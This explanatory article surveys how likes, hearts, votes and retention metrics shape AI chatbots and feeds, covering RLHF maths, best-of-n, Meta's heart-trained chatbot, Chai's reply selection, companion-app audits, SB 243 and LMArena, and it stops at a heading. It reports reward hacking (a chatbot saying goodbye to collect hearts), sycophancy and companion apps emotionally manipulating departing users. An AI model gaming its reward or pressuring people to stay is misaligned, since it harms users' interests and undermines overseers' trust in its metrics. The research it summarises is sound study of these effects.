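# How likes, votes and clicks shape the behaviour of AI agents

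## How a count of likes can change what an agent writes

Engagement metrics measure how an audience reacts to a piece of content, through likes, upvotes, clicks, replies, time spent and return visits. *Beyond Likes* (2025) describes how social media users read these metrics to judge what other people think of a post, and how ranking algorithms use them to determine who sees it next. Until recently the author of a post was nearly always a person, but it can now be an AI agent, meaning here a language model that acts over several steps, for example by reading a feed, writing a post and answering the replies.

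A language model's output depends on its input text (the prompt, plus any memory its software adds) and on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Likes can affect either one. They can also change what readers see without affecting either, if somebody uses them to decide which posts or models to keep.

### Why platforms and developers use these counts

For platforms, the reason is mostly money. At Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said revenue depends mainly on how engaging the company's apps are and how well it turns that engagement into income. Advertising brought in $58.1 billion of the quarter's $59.9 billion in revenue. Ranking changes that raised views of ordinary Facebook posts by 7% had the largest quarterly revenue effect of any Facebook product launches in two years.

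Most large platforms rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a workshop between platform staff and academics. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months. Some of that drop probably has other causes, since the normal ranking contains many terms besides predicted engagement.

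Developers of language models have a different reason for using likes. They usually pay annotators to compare answers, which is expensive, whereas likes are free. Few messages get a like, but a big product can still collect many. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on only about 0.1% of its messages, but Meta still had 100,000 hearted messages to train on.

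The quality of this feedback is worse. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that silence is ambiguous, because a user who is happy with an answer may never click anything. Poor feedback can still be useful, though. In an experiment in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), a model scored 27% on a set of maths tests before training, 32.8% after training on casual user-style comments and about 35% after training on careful reviews. Another model wrote the casual comments in imitation of users, so the result is only a rough guide to the effect of real user comments.

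### Three routes from the count to the text

In-context adaptation is a change in a model's output caused by text in its prompt or memory, with the weights unchanged. Suppose an agent sees its last ten posts with their like counts. The two jokes got the most likes, and its next post is a joke. To test whether the counts caused this, a researcher can keep the model fixed and shuffle the counts among the posts. If the next post changes with the shuffle, the counts caused the change, and deleting them should remove the effect. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) describes similar controlled tests in a simulated version of the Chinese network Weibo, where agents see popularity cues next to each post. Researchers could also look for the effect on a real site such as Moltbook, a social network of AI agents with upvotes.

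There is good reason to think that models yield to feedback in the prompt. *COBALT* (2026), a paper on code generation, gave models incorrect test cases as feedback, and even recent models often followed them instead of sticking with a correct program. A failed test is a much more explicit signal than a low like count, so the effect of likes may differ in size.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of an already trained model. For example, Han and colleagues trained a chatbot to write messages that would attract more of Meta's hearts. If the old and new models respond differently to the same prompt with no counts in it, the weights have changed. Attributing the difference to the hearts requires comparing the new model with one that had the same training without them. Han and colleagues could make this comparison because they trained three versions of Meta's Llama model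 that differed only in how much the training emphasised predicted hearts.

Selection means keeping some outputs, agents or models and discarding others according to a score. A marketing tool might draft four posts and publish the one with the highest predicted clicks, which changes the mix of posts readers see without changing the model. A developer can also select between whole models by running an A/B test, which randomly gives each user one of two versions, and keeping the version with more return visits. Detecting selection requires comparing what was kept with everything the model produced, or with a random sample of that output of the same size as what was kept.

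These routes overlap in practice. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures per prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. A public dataset, JourneyDB, contains only the enlarged pictures, so a later model that trains on it learns from users' choices even though the dataset includes no votes.

### Turning reactions into a score

Training a model involves scoring a huge number of drafts, far more than any audience could read. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that predicts the score people would give an output. If the data are comparisons between two answers, the standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns wins into scores. With scores a and b for outputs A and B:

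chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 0.405 gives the higher scorer a 60% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change these chances. Training finds the scores that make the observed wins and losses most probable.

Users give a heart to a single reply rather than choosing between two, so Han and colleagues used a yes-or-no classifier that estimates the chance of a heart. Its average score predicted the change in real hearts well, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of the chatbot. Meta could therefore use it to block the release of any version predicted to get fewer hearts, which is another example of selection.

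In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high scorers more probable. Pushed hard enough, this can ruin a good model, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Take outputs from the new model, work out how many times more probable each one is under the new model than under the old, and average the natural logarithms of those ratios. The unit is the nat, and identical models are 0 nats apart. The training goal is then:

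average score − β × KL divergence from the starting model

Here β sets the size of the penalty on the distance. The ideal solution multiplies each output's old probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose 2% of a model's posts are false, and false posts score 0.405 higher than accurate ones, which corresponds to the 60% win rate above. With the audience's taste unchanged, the false share rises to 3% if β = 1 and to 54% if β = 0.1.

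### Best-of-n and its limit

Best-of-n gets a similar result with no training. The model produces n candidates and the software keeps the one with the highest score. The resulting distance from the starting model is at most ln n − (n−1)/n nats. Researchers had long treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper limit and that the true distance can be much smaller. For example, if a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the score favours 1, the distance can't exceed 0.69 nats, the value for always outputting 1, but the formula keeps growing with n. For long texts, the formula is nearly exact when n is modest, because the candidates almost never include the same text twice.

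The table shows this limit and Beirami and colleagues' cap of n/(n+1) on how often the chosen output can beat an ordinary one. The last column is for the model with 2% false posts, paired with the worst possible scorer, which ranks every false post above every accurate one.

| n | Limit on distance (nats) | Highest win rate over the starting model | False posts under the worst scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
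| 2 | 0.19 | 67% | 4% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 8% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 28% |

So a modest limit on the overall distance leaves plenty of room for a rare fault to become common. The limit also applies only to a single pick, whereas Han and colleagues used best-of-4 repeatedly, updating the model on the winners as they went, and relied on a KL penalty to limit drift.

### A worked example: 2% false posts

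Now suppose the audience is much milder and the process runs for many rounds. The model again writes a false post 2% of the time, but a false post beats an accurate one in only 60% of comparisons. In each round, the model writes posts in pairs, the winner of each pair survives, and the next model writes false posts exactly as often as they appear among the winners.

Call the false share p. Both posts in a pair are false with probability p², and then the winner is certainly false. The pair is mixed with probability 2p(1−p), and then the false post wins 60% of the time. The new false share is:

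p² + 0.6 × 2p(1−p) = 1.2p − 0.2p²

The share of false posts is 2.4% after one round, a change nobody would notice, but it reaches about 11% after ten rounds and passes half in the twenty-first. Each round adds 0.2p(1−p), where p is the current share. The share therefore stays at zero if the model writes no false posts, but if it writes even a few, the share rises faster each round until it reaches about half.

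*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves the general version, for any number of candidates. If each model trains only on the winners, the outputs converge on the highest-scoring things the first model could produce, and the rest disappear. The paper also shows that when people choose among a very large number of candidates, t rounds of this are equivalent to reinforcement learning with a penalty of β = 1/t. Ten rounds would give the 54% above, compared with 11% when people choose between pairs.

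The example assumes that models copy their training data perfectly and that developers add no other data. In practice, copying is imperfect and developers do mix in other data, which can change the result a lot. If half of every round's data comes from the original 2% mix, the false share settles at about 2.5%. Audiences can also change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models users whose tastes drift toward whatever the model produces. With purely synthetic data, an option with a big enough head start becomes permanently dominant, but with enough outside data the system reaches the same stable point wherever it starts.

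### Why the count and the goal come apart

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what somebody actually wants. Likes, for example, stand in for satisfaction, usefulness or quality. Platforms have little choice but to rely on proxies, because they can see clicks and watch time but not whether anyone is better off. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) argues this by comparing platforms with restaurants, which at least know the nutritional content of their food.

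Optimizing for likes can make them a worse measure of quality. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, cites Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A post can earn likes by being accurate, funny, flattering or outrageous, and optimization increases whatever mix of these most easily produces a high score. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators competing for engagement and finds that they invest in both quality and tricks, and that users can end up worse off than with random recommendations.

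Choosing a better proxy helps only to a limited extent. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They proved that, over all possible ways of behaving, this holds only if the proxy or the true reward gives everything the same score. This worst-case result shows that a bad way to raise the score exists, but not whether training will find it.

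Meta trained a chatbot to collect hearts from users, and this changed what it wrote. Hearts had looked like a sensible proxy for whether users would keep coming back, because users who gave them at a ten-point higher rate on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week. But that correlation was measured before the chatbot was trained to collect hearts. Users often leave a heart as they sign off, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the most heavily optimized chatbot got 28% more hearts. It also used "bye" in 2.8% of responses, up from 0.72%, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Its score on a separate measure of helpfulness fell by 16%. It said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish. The versions differed only in the weight given to hearts,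 and users were assigned to them at random, so there is little doubt that this weight caused the differences.

The same pressure can produce sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update of April 2025 because of this fault. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that optimization increases a behaviour exactly when that behaviour correlates with high reward (more precisely, with e^(score/β)) among the starting model's own outputs. To test how often this holds for agreeing with a user's mistake, they took a set of questions containing a wrong belief, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The answers that agreed scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions.

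Best-of-n made the model more sycophantic on those questions as n grew, and more truthful on the others. So whether the optimization does harm depends on what the raters liked. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since people tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs. They did not test this. If they're right, hearts and thumbs-up on chatbot replies are especially prone to the bias, because they always come from the person who wrote the prompt.

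## Human posters on feeds ranked by engagement

People have been writing for feeds ranked by engagement for years, so there is far more evidence about them than about AI agents. The ranking affects what readers see in two ways. It changes which posts reach them, even if every author keeps writing as before. It also changes how many likes each author gets, and authors who notice this may write differently. The first effect resembles selection among a model's outputs, and the second resembles in-context adaptation or fine-tuning, depending on how long the change lasts.

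Researchers have tested ranking with randomized experiments on thousands of users. The evidence on feedback is weaker and mostly observational.

### What Twitter's ranking picked out

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter's feed in February 2023. Around then, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten types of engagement for each tweet, including retweets, replies and lingering for at least two minutes. For each of 806 US users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown, using a browser extension, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. Both lists came from the same moment, so the people posting had no time to react, and differences between the lists come from the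 ranking.

Tweets in the engagement feed expressed more anger than tweets in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (using the chronological feed's standard deviation). Among political tweets, the gap was 0.75. The engagement feed's political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 each, and they left users feeling worse about that side, by 0.17.

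In Twitter's own A/B tests, the engagement feed made people spend more time on the site. But when Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like these, the engagement feed scored only 0.06 higher overall, and 0.18 lower for political tweets. So the ranking was good at finding tweets people would react to, but it made little difference overall to whether they wanted to see them.

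An obvious fix is to rank by what users say they want, which Milli and colleagues simulated by re-sorting each user's roughly twenty tweets according to their answers. The resulting top ten were less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. A real platform might do better because it could choose from far more than twenty tweets.

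The audit can't detect any effect of engagement ranking on how people write. If years of ranking had led Twitter's users to write angrier tweets, those tweets would appear in both lists.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X (formerly Twitter) to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. The algorithm favoured posts that were already popular. The median post had 933 likes in the algorithmic feed and 40 in the chronological one. Posts from news organizations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed, while posts from political activists appeared 27% more often. Conservative posts appeared 20% more often and liberal posts 3% more often.

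People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people who try the algorithm start following conservative activists and keep following them after they switch it off. The two groups may also differ in other ways, since only 24% of participants initially used the chronological feed, and they had chosen it.

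If the algorithm leads users to follow new accounts, their chronological feeds will include posts from those accounts too. The audit by Milli and colleagues would then probably underestimate how much ranking changes what people see.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) tested the effect of political posts expressing attitudes such as partisan hostility or support for undemocratic practices. A language model identified these posts, and for a week a browser extension moved them down the feeds of some participants and added more of them to the feeds of others. Across 1,256 people, seeing fewer such posts raised warmth toward the other party by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more lowered it by 2.5 points. People also reported less anger while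 scrolling when they saw fewer of these posts, and more anger when they saw more.

Neither change had a statistically significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than milder ones. This seems to conflict with the Twitter audit, where ranking amplified anger more than any other emotion. However, the two teams measured different things, a year apart, and the platform changed a lot in between. Also, most of the posts that Piccardi and colleagues compared had already been through X's ranking. A mild post has to be engaging in some other way to get into that feed, so the comparison may hide an advantage that hostile posts had earlier.

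*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of X, Facebook and Reddit over six months around the 2024 US election. One ranking moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down, another added news from credible sources, and a third used a form of bridging, favouring posts that both Republicans and Democrats would value. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other one shrank by an average of 1.5 points on a 100-point scale across the five rankings.

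Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. So X's ranking wasn't maximizing the time people spent there, and the platform could have had both slightly more engagement and slightly less polarization. However, participants reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the added news and with posts that challenged political stereotypes.

None of these experiments could show how posters would respond if a whole platform changed its ranking. A few thousand people saw different posts, while almost everyone else's feed stayed the same, so the number of likes a poster received would hardly have changed. Stray and colleagues suspect that a platform-wide change would have larger effects, because popular posters would adapt to it.

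### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it was changing its News Feed ranking for everyone to favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning posts that got people talking to friends and family. The *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) described the results using internal documents. The new formula gave a like one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty.

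Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts toward outrage and sensationalism, which drew comments and reactions and so reached more people. One Polish party's social media team told them that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. The researchers also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

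The party's figure is its own estimate, and there was no comparison group of parties under the old formula. Politicians also have an obvious motive to blame Facebook for their negativity. Even so, this evidence is valuable because the change applied to every author at once and they had months to respond. Ranking and feedback worked together, as the formula determined which posts spread, and professional authors studied those posts and wrote more like them.

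For posts about civic issues and health, Facebook later removed the part of the formula that boosted posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares.

### What likes do to the next post

Ordinary users can see how many likes their posts get, even without a team to study their reach. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* cites Brady and colleagues' earlier analysis of Twitter posts, in which each word that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20% more retweets. Later attempts to replicate this kind of finding had mixed results, according to Milli and colleagues, and the early studies didn't account for whom users had chosen to follow.

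*How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether feedback on tweets changes what people post later. It used software to detect moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. When a user's outraged tweets got more likes and retweets than usual, that user tended to express more outrage afterwards. The effect was small. A doubling of feedback predicted about 2–3% more outrage the next day, though these daily changes could add up.

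A growing scandal could produce the same pattern, since outrage would earn more likes as the scandal grew and people would also have more to be outraged about. Brady and colleagues therefore ran two experiments with 240 people on a mock version of Twitter, where they controlled the feedback. Participants learned to choose outraged tweets when those earned more likes. On Twitter itself, users in politically extreme networks, where outrage was common, were less sensitive to likes. They seem to have been guided by what others in their network were posting.

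Likes also influence other readers, which makes them a poor measure of what an author did well. In an experiment on 101,281 comments on a social news site, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013, *Social Influence Bias*) gave some new comments a single fake upvote at random. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote these comments, and their final ratings were 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them. In a similar experiment on Reddit, artificial upvotes led to more real upvotes and replies.

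Muchnik and colleagues gave randomly chosen comments a fake upvote, which raised their final ratings by 25% on average. The comments with and without the fake upvote were equally good on average, so an author can't learn what to write from the increase. It would still look like approval to the author, and it would count as approval in training a model on the votes. The study measured the ratings of the original comments. A good test of feedback would also assign upvotes at random, but then compare what the authors write next.

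*Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2024), the closest large study of authors, is observational. It covers 100 Reddit communities in 2020. It matched authors who had just written a post scoring in the top quarter for their community with authors whose post scored in the bottom half, based on earlier scores, posting frequency, account age, common phrases in the post and other factors. It then compared how each group's behaviour changed from the two weeks before the post to the two weeks after.

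| Outcome in the next two weeks | Change after a highly upvoted post |
|---|---|
| Average score of later posts | +57% |
| Posts per day | +2.2% |
| Posts removed by moderators per day | −2.6% |
| Difference in text from the upvoted post | +0.3% |

The 57% stands out, but the other changes are tiny. Lambert and colleagues conclude that upvotes encourage people to write better posts. If so, the improvement hardly shows in the text, because people's later posts didn't become more similar to the one that had done well. They may have improved in ways the text comparison missed, such as choosing a better time to post or a better picture. Or they may already have been improving when they wrote the successful post, in which case their later posts would have scored higher without any feedback. Matching on past behaviour can't rule this out.

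The results vary plausibly between people. Newcomers showed larger changes in how often they posted and how often moderators removed their posts, and their later posts stayed closer to the one that had succeeded. Later scores rose less for people who were used to high scores, which fits the prediction from the psychology of rewards that repeated rewards have less effect.

People can also pick up a style with no reward at all. *Algorithmic Cultivation* (Pal, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared users of the social network Bluesky who had started liking, reposting or replying to posts in one of three opt-in feeds with similar users who never did. Afterwards, the first group's own posts moved closer to the feed's style and subject matter. But a person who starts liking posts in a science feed has probably become more interested in science, and might have written about it anyway. Even if the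 whole effect is real, it comes from reading and taking part, and the study doesn't show that likes on the users' own posts contributed.

### A model of clickbait and quality

If authors do respond to ranking, the next question is what they will end up writing. *Clickbait vs. Quality* treats this as a game between creators who each make one post and compete to have it shown. Each creator chooses an amount of quality, which users like, and an amount of clickbait, which they dislike. Both raise engagement. In the paper's simplest version, the formulas are:

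engagement = quality + clickbait

cost to the creator = quality + γ × clickbait

value to the user = α + quality − clickbait/t

The parameter γ is the effort that clickbait takes. It is always below 1, so getting engagement takes less effort with clickbait than with quality. The parameter α is the value of a post made with no effort, and t is the user's tolerance for clickbait.

The creators choose at the same time, and then a user arrives. The platform leaves out any post with negative value to that user and shows the remaining post with the highest engagement. The winner earns 1, and every creator bears their own costs whether they win or not. Creators know the formulas, and users can tell in advance whether a post is worth their time. The last assumption is generous, since clickbait usually works by hiding whether a post is worth the user's time.

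No creator can safely make the same post every time, because a rival could beat it by adding slightly more clickbait. So at equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone, creators randomize. In the version used below, they randomize so that a post's chance of winning equals its cost. A post that costs 0.6 wins 60% of the time, and creators make no profit on average.

Suppose there are two creators, an effortless post is worth 1 to the user (α = 1), and t = 1. If adding clickbait takes no effort, each creator picks a quality level at random between 0 and 1, then adds clickbait until the post is worth nothing to the user, because any more would get it left out. The table shows the average post users see, calculated from the paper's equilibrium formulas.

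| Ranking | Cost of clickbait (γ) | Quality | Clickbait | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| By engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| By engagement | 0.1 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 0.003 |
| By engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| By quality | any | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

With random ranking, posters have no reason to make an effort, so users get an effortless post worth 1. If clickbait takes no effort, engagement ranking gives users much better posts, but the clickbait cancels out the whole benefit and leaves them with 0. The paper proves that if all users have the same tolerance and effortless posts have some value, engagement ranking always leaves users worse off than random ranking. If users differ in tolerance, either ranking can be better for them.

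The table also shows the paper's oddest result: raising the cost of clickbait lowers quality. Creators still need clickbait to win, and the prize is still 1, so whatever they spend on clickbait leaves less for quality. The paper suggests that platforms might therefore improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, since this would lower the cost of gaming them. But a platform trying to serve its users shouldn't aim for quality alone. In this example, when the cost of clickbait rises from 0 to 0.5, quality falls by more than three quarters, yet the value to users rises slightly because clickbait falls by even more.

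Quality and clickbait rise together at equilibrium, because users tolerate more clickbait in a better post. If users differ enough in their tolerance, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality would, because each creator then aims at one narrow group and has little reason to invest in quality.

The Twitter audit is broadly consistent with the model. The engagement feed held people's attention longer, but they barely preferred its tweets, and they liked its political tweets less. The Facebook episode supports the assumption that creators, at least professional ones, respond to the formula.

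The other points of agreement are weaker. *Clickbait vs. Quality* checks whether quality and clickbait rise together using the survey data behind the Twitter audit, measuring clickbait by the author's anger and quality by the number of likes. Angrier tweets got more likes, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in the engagement feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. But likes are themselves an engagement metric, so the same correlation would appear if angry tweets attracted more likes without being any better.

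Stray and colleagues found that people spent more time on X under rankings that gave less weight to engagement. The model has a similar result about lost engagement, but there it happens because creators change what they make, and creators in the experiment had no reason to do so. More likely, X's ranking was just not very good at maximizing time.

The studies of likes fit the model worst. In the model, creators know the ranking formula and respond to it perfectly, but the Twitter users changed by a few percent and the Reddit users hardly changed their text. The model probably describes newspapers and political parties better than people who post for fun.

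### What may not carry over to language models

The findings about ranking should mostly apply to posts written by AI, as long as the readers are people. A feed that promotes angry posts will also promote an angry post by a language model. The findings may not apply when the readers are also AI agents, as on Moltbook, because agents may not upvote the same posts that people would.

The findings about feedback are a much less reliable guide to AI agents. People post for many reasons besides likes. In reinforcement learning, a model's behaviour shifts towards whatever raises its score, with little to limit this except the other goals and penalties that developers include. The jump in goodbyes from Meta's chatbot was far bigger than any change in what people wrote in the Twitter or Reddit studies. But a model, unlike a person, has no record of how popular last week's post was unless somebody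 supplies the counts.

People also get used to praise, as the Reddit users with high scores seem to have done, but an ordinary reward model gives the thousandth flattering answer the same score as the first.

Human posters and AI agents also differ in how much effort a post takes. In the clickbait model, quality takes more effort because a person has to do research or check facts. A language model can write a careful headline almost as easily as a sensational one, and can produce dozens of each for the software to choose from, but checking whether the post is true still takes extra work. The effects of learning also differ in scale, because a person who learns that outrage attracts engagement changes only one account, while a developer who trains a model on the same lesson changes every copy of that model.

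Imitation may be the hardest thing to separate from the effect of likes. Language models readily continue in the style of the text in their prompt, so an agent that reads an angry feed may write angry posts even if it never sees a like. If agents on a ranked feed become angrier over time, this could be just because the ranking determines what they read.

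## Chai and LMArena: replies and models chosen by users' reactions

Users' reactions can shape a chatbot's behaviour even if the model has no information about them, whereas a person posting on a feed has to notice what gets likes before it can change how they write. A chatbot company can generate several replies to each message and send the one that users will probably react to best, or it can build several models and release whichever does best with users. Chai, an app where people chat with AI friends and fictional characters, has used the first method. LMArena, a website where visitors vote on chatbots' answers, helps developers with the second.

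### How Chai picked its replies

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes Chai's system. The chatbot was GPT-J, a small open model that Chai had fine-tuned on novels because training on ordinary conversations made it dull. Models have improved a lot since then, and the app may work quite differently now.

The researchers labelled replies by what users did next, instead of paying annotators. Under the first rule, a reply was good if the user sent another message after it. Later experiments required two more messages. Under the second rule, a reply was bad if the user pressed the button to get a different one. A third rule used star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies. The full dataset contained 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply.

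They then trained a reward model, based on the even smaller GPT-2, to read the recent conversation and estimate the chance that a reply was good. For each user message, GPT-J wrote four replies and the app sent the one with the highest estimate (best-of-n with n = 4). Choosing from 16 replies made conversations about 14% longer still, but it takes four times as much computing, and users dislike waiting. An artificial one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

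Chai measured the effect with A/B tests of the chatbot with and without the reward model. The first round lasted at least twelve hours and compared the average number of messages users sent per conversation. The best reward models went on to a second round, which had at least 10,000 new users in each group and counted how many used the chatbot on the thirtieth day. The table shows the results of one thirty-day test relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

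| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Chai assigned users at random, so selecting replies almost certainly caused these gains. The gains are relative, though, and Irvine and colleagues don't give the underlying rates. A 30% increase could mean that 13% of users came back instead of 10%. The paper is also visibly a draft, with an X in place of a few numbers.

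Irvine and colleagues expected long conversations and return visits to go together, since captivating replies should encourage both. But in the first two rows, the reward model that lengthened conversations the most did the least for retention, and the gap is larger than the margins of error, which are about 4.5 points for each retention figure. So longer conversations don't necessarily mean that users want to come back.

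The researchers didn't measure whether users were better off, for example whether they were less lonely, in a better mood or glad to have spent more time on the app. Users asked for a different reply less often, which suggests that they liked the selected replies somewhat more. But the researchers didn't analyse the content of those replies, so the results don't show whether the replies were, say, funnier or just more flattering.

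### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Chai's first rule counts a reply as good if the user answers it, so the last reply in a conversation always counts as bad. If a user says good night and the chatbot says good night back, for example, the chatbot's reply counts as a failure unless the user writes again. Selecting replies by this rule should favour ones that keep users from leaving. Meta's hearts had the opposite bias, and its chatbot ended up saying goodbye too much.

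Many companion apps send such replies. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six of the most downloaded apps, including Chai. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app and classified them by hand.

Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used emotional manipulation. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Most often, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon. Some companions claimed to need the user, and a few role-played grabbing the user's arm. The sixth, a wellbeing app named Flourish, never did any of this.

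These tactics keep people talking, at least for a minute or two. In one experiment, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. On average, they sent 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds after a neutral reply, compared with 3.6 messages and 98 seconds after a reply that hinted at one more thing to say. All five tactics tested had some effect. Curiosity and anger partly explained the effect, but enjoyment didn't. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Something similar may have happened at Chai, where conversations could get much longer without a matching rise in retention.

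The audit can't show whether the apps picked up these tactics from training on retention. De Freitas and colleagues saw only the replies, and they leave open whether the behaviour comes from optimization, developers' prompts or side effects of fine-tuning. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, they talked to randomly chosen popular characters. A character written as a jealous boyfriend will object to a goodbye even without training on retention. Users had also helped select these characters by making them popular. Comparing the other apps with Flourish doesn't isolate the effect of the business model, because Flourish also has a different purpose.

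Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though it had once selected replies to keep users talking. This is only weak evidence against the retention theory, since Chai may have changed its system after 2023. A proper test would send the same farewells to two versions of one model that are identical except that one was trained or selected for retention.

### California's companion chatbot law

California regulated these apps in October 2025 with *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). According to *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI laws, operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI and maintain protocols to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. They must also give minors extra protections and report each year on how often they referred users to crisis services. The law provides civil remedies for violations. According to The Decoder's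 *California set to pass first US law on AI companion chatbots*, the law would take effect on January 1, 2026, and the yearly reports would start in July 2027.

A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a stricter clause in an earlier draft of the bill, which would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The clause was still in the July 3, 2025 version, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025).

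Later amendments dropped it. In its place, the bill's digest, as reproduced by the news organization CalMatters, lists a duty to disclose that the chatbot is an AI. Lawmakers also replaced outside audits with self-reporting and limited the three-hourly reminders to users known to be minors, according to a later California Legislature analysis. So SB 243 doesn't stop a company from choosing replies by how long they keep people talking, provided it meets the other requirements.

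### How LMArena turns votes into a ranking

LMArena began as a UC Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once, as Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. A model therefore gains more by beating a strong opponent than a weak one, and two models' scores can be compared even if they were never matched against each other.

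LMArena scales these scores so that a model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead means winning 51.4%. Models near the top often differ by only a few points, so small errors can change their order.

Developers can also test unreleased models on LMArena under made-up names and see the scores privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 such models from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, but none from academic labs. A developer could test many variants and publish only the best one. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had a stake in the findings.

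To see how much luck could affect a model's LMArena score, researchers submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

### How picking the best score inflates it

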